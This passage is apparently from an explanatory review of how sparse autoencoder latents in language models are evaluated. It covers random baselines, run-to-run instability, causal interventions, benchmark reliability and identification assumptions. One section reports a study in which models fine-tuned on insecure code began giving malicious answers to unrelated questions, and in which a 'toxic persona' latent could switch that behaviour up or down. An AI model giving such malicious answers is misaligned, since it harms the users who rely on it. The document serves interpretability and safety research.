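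Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, but don't conclude that the autoencoders are useless. They recommend that anyone with a new design train the same three baselines and report the difference between the design and the baselines on each test. Training may have little effect on a readable latent's direction, so a high score alone doesn't show that the direction is a real part of the model.

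### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they also fed a normal model random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

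They scored labels by fuzzing and reported the probability that the scorer rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on a one-layer model also found a clear difference between trained and random versions.

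The labels on a random model's latents can be correct. A random model gives each word its own vector, and its layers scramble this vector without erasing it, so an autoencoder can easily find a latent that fires on one word. The model represents the word in the weakest sense, because its activations carry the information in a simple format. But it has learned nothing about language, and its output is useless.

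Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract latents than random ones. To check this, they measured the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low if the latent fires on only one or a few. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. So the trained models' latents differed in the expected way, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference. Entropy can't replace the score, however, because it was also high in the control, where the latents had no meaning.

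The comparison shows that a high average score doesn't rule out trivial latents, but it doesn't show that a particular latent in a trained model is trivial. A latent that fires whenever a speaker is sarcastic, across many different wordings, would be hard to explain by word identity alone. A researcher can check this by training an autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights and looking for a similar latent there.

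### Autoencoders from different random starts

If latents were the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair one to one, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The share was 42% for a small Pythia model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had 131,000 latents.

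With nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the latents in each still had no partner in the other eight. Latents found in more runs had better interpretability scores on average, but some unshared ones were also very readable. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865, although its match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10.

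The autoencoder's design makes a large difference. Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders found more than 90% of latents shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of latents is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people shouldn't read it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

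A latent that is missing from another run may still reflect something real. Suppose the model stores some information in a three-dimensional part of its activation space. One run might place its latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets are perpendicular and cover the same space, but the highest similarity between a latent from one run and a latent from the other is 0.67, so the usual threshold would count none of them as shared.

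Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and the average rate was about 0.75. Although the unstable latents differed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time.

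Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Its predictions worsened more when they removed stable latents than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

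Checking whether a latent reappears is therefore an easy way to screen it before making claims about the model. The check can't confirm the latent's label, just as a topic that appears in every run of a topic model may still combine health insurance with reproductive rights. These experiments also don't show that the model uses any particular stable latent, because they removed latents in large groups.

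### Necessity and sufficiency

To find out whether a model uses a particular latent, researchers change the latent and watch the output. They can ask two questions about a behaviour such as replying in Arabic:

- The latent is **necessary** for the behaviour, on some set of prompts, if the behaviour stops when the researcher holds the latent at zero.
- The latent is **sufficient** for the behaviour if raising it produces the behaviour on prompts where it wouldn't otherwise occur.

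Necessity and sufficiency usually come in degrees. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic, but only 40 when the latent is set to zero. Then the latent is necessary for at least 56 of the replies. If raising the latent on 100 English prompts produces 30 replies in Arabic, raising it is sufficient for those 30.

Raising a latent can change the model's output even when setting it to zero does not, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the model replies in Arabic whenever either of two latents is active. Raising one is enough to produce Arabic, but zeroing one changes nothing while the other is active. If the model instead needs both, zeroing either stops the Arabic replies, but raising one does nothing unless the other is also active. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could wrongly dismiss a latent.

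The size of the change matters too. Raising a latent to ten times its highest normal value may make the model write Arabic through computations that never happen on ordinary text. Zeroing a latent may stop the model from replying in Arabic only because it now writes gibberish. The researcher therefore needs to check that the model can still do other things, and that changes of the same size to random latents don't have the same effect.

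*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) arranges interpretability claims by the evidence they need. Its example is a model refusing harmful requests. If the model's activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that the change has this effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that those activations are the model's only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

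An average effect also doesn't show what would have happened on a particular prompt. Raising a latent might make the model refuse 20 requests it would have answered and answer 20 it would have refused. The refusal rate would stay the same even though 40 outcomes had changed.

Joshi and colleagues place automated labels at the lowest of these levels because the labels only predict which texts activate a latent. Such a prediction doesn't show whether the latent causes refusal or only accompanies it.

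### Readability and steering

Steering a model by raising a latent is mainly a test of sufficiency. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models to see whether those with more readable latents were also better for steering. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the latent's concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

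steering score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so gibberish that repeats the concept does not count as a success.

The rankings of the autoencoders by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall's τ of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. The relationship was strongest among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token (τ = 0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

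Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much raising each one changed the model's probabilities for the next word. This improved steering scores by about 50% over Arad and colleagues' selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability dropped to around zero.

The study compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether a readable latent is better for steering than an unreadable one in the same autoencoder. The drop to zero may also have a statistical cause, since keeping only the most effective latents leaves less variation in steering for interpretability to predict. Even so, choosing an autoencoder for its interpretability score would clearly have done little to improve steering. All the evidence comes from raising latents' activations, so it doesn't show how much the models depended on those latents in ordinary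 use.

### The reliability of the benchmarks

Such comparisons depend on the scores being good measures. Many of the scores come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated six of these tests much as a psychologist would evaluate a questionnaire. He repeated them with different random seeds, tracked their scores during autoencoder training, and compared some of them with the known truth on artificial activations.

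Two tests failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents linked to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for other categories. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes latents for gender. Both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, so a barely trained autoencoder would score higher than a finished one. On artificial activations, an autoencoder built to be perfect scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of 10 latents.

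These two tests measure how removing latents affects a classifier that the researcher trained. They don't measure the effect on the language model's own output, so even a reliable version would mainly show where information is, without testing whether the model relies on it.

The best test in the audit was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It tracked real differences between very different autoencoders but didn't reliably separate similar ones. The automated interpretability score varied little when Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder, and he calculates that a difference of about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be chance. But among similar autoencoders, the score depended more on the random start and the stage of training than on the setting he varied. He couldn't check the score against ground truth, because artificial features have no meaning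 for a label to describe. The most widely used measure of readability therefore gives repeatable results, but this method hasn't tested whether it is a valid measure of an autoencoder's quality.

Chanin found that differences below 0.035 between single runs of the ordinary probing test could be noise. In the earlier comparison with random baselines, the headline gap between the frozen and trained autoencoders was 0.03, which is below that threshold.

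### Latents that are hard to read but have a function

Researchers who look only at readable latents may miss important parts of the model. Most latents fire rarely, but some fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and the passages that activate them often have nothing obvious in common. Researchers did not know whether these dense latents were just a side effect of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of Gemma 2 2B's activations that dense latents cover and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the part covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. So the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

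Some of these latents have an identifiable function. One group in the last layers barely affects which word the model predicts as most likely, and the passages that activate these latents are hard to interpret. But removing certain latents in this group changed how uncertain the model was about the next word far more than removing random latents did. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held fixed a later step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step.

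Another group of latents promotes next words that begin with a particular letter. Someone looking for a common feature in the passages that activate such a latent could easily find none, because its role concerns the next word.

A third group of latents has no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues raised one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the idea that latent tracked in that text. A language model judge could usually identify which of the two ideas a continuation matched, but when it was given examples from other texts instead, it rated most continuations unclear. A single label across all texts would therefore be wrong for these latents, even though they affect the output.

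Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they think some may be noisy mixtures. Still, the examples show that low readability is weak evidence that a latent has no function.

### Persona latents

Reading latents and then intervening on them can also work well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for latents that were more active after this training than before.

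One latent, which the researchers called a "toxic persona" latent, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activation in the original model produced malicious answers, and lowering it in the badly trained models made such answers less common. Its activation also helped predict which models would behave badly.

This is much stronger evidence than a readable label. The researchers changed the latent in both directions, and each time the output changed as expected from the label. The first intervention is evidence that the latent is sufficient for the behavior, and the second is some evidence that it is necessary. The label also suggested that the training had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from earlier text, an explanation nobody could have inferred from the size of the effect alone.

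The finding holds even if the autoencoder hasn't found the model's true units. Another autoencoder might split the same behaviour between two latents, but the interventions still show that this direction affects malicious answers. They don't show that the direction is the only cause, or that "toxic persona" is a better name for it than, say, "villain's dialogue". Choosing between the names would require texts that separate the two, such as malicious advice in a neutral voice.

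### Why validation doesn't identify a cause

Even interventions in both directions can mislead. Suppose a model's activations include two numbers, u and v. On ordinary text, u is 1 if a passage is in Arabic and 0 otherwise, while v is always 0. Later layers don't use u, but the model would write in Arabic if v were above zero. Suppose also that an autoencoder has a latent whose direction is halfway between the two, along (1, 1) ÷ √2.

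The latent is active on Arabic passages because of u, so it is labelled "Arabic text". Raising it on an English passage changes (u, v) from (0, 0) to, for example, (0.5, 0.5), and the model writes in Arabic because v is now above zero. Removing the latent's direction from an Arabic passage changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which can also disturb the output because v has never been negative. On ordinary text, the model never uses the information that the latent tracks, even though the label is accurate and both interventions have an effect.

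Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, discuss a real case of this problem. Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of a model's activations can change its behaviour as expected, even when the behaviour doesn't normally depend on the part the researchers had in mind. Lin and Liu draw the general lesson that "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as an interpretability score or the effect of steering, measures what happened in a test. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the result to identify a single cause. In the example with u and v, the missing assumption is that the intervention works through the same route as the model's ordinary computation.

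For sparse autoencoders, Lin and Liu list four assumptions that researchers often leave unstated: that the latents match the model's own basis for its features, that they can't be broken into simpler ones, that each has a single meaning, and that together they include everything relevant. The differences between latents learned from different random starts are evidence against the first assumption. Lin and Liu also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and that latents from larger autoencoders could be decomposed into others.

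Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to see how common the problem is and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In a larger check, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which were unlikely to reveal one. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audit therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

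Lin and Liu ask for five disclosures. For the claim that a model relies on an "Arabic text" latent to reply in Arabic, they might look like this:

1. **State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.** This one is, because it is about what produces the replies.
2. **Name the strategy that supports it.** The researchers zero the latent on Arabic prompts and raise it on English ones.
3. **List the assumptions in the main text, with reasons for believing them.** One is that these changes act through the same route as ordinary Arabic prompts.
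4. **Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it.** The researchers could keep the latent within its normal range, and check whether the parts of its direction that affect the output also vary on ordinary text.
5. **Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.** If the route is different, the researchers can still say that the latent is able to make the model write in Arabic, but not that the model normally relies on it.

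Some researchers may object that they are doing engineering and only need a method that works. Lin and Liu reply that such papers can avoid causal language. This is reasonable for someone who wants a model to write in Arabic today, but less satisfactory for someone who uses the latent to monitor a model, because whether the method keeps working on new prompts depends on the same assumptions even if the paper avoids causal language.

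Lin and Liu also acknowledge that the disclosures could turn into boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict. The assumptions listed should be the ones the claim depends on. For example, researchers need to assume that their autoencoder has found every feature in the model if they report that no latent for malicious behaviour exists, but not if they report that raising one latent produces malicious answers. The missing features in the artificial tests are a good reason to doubt that assumption.
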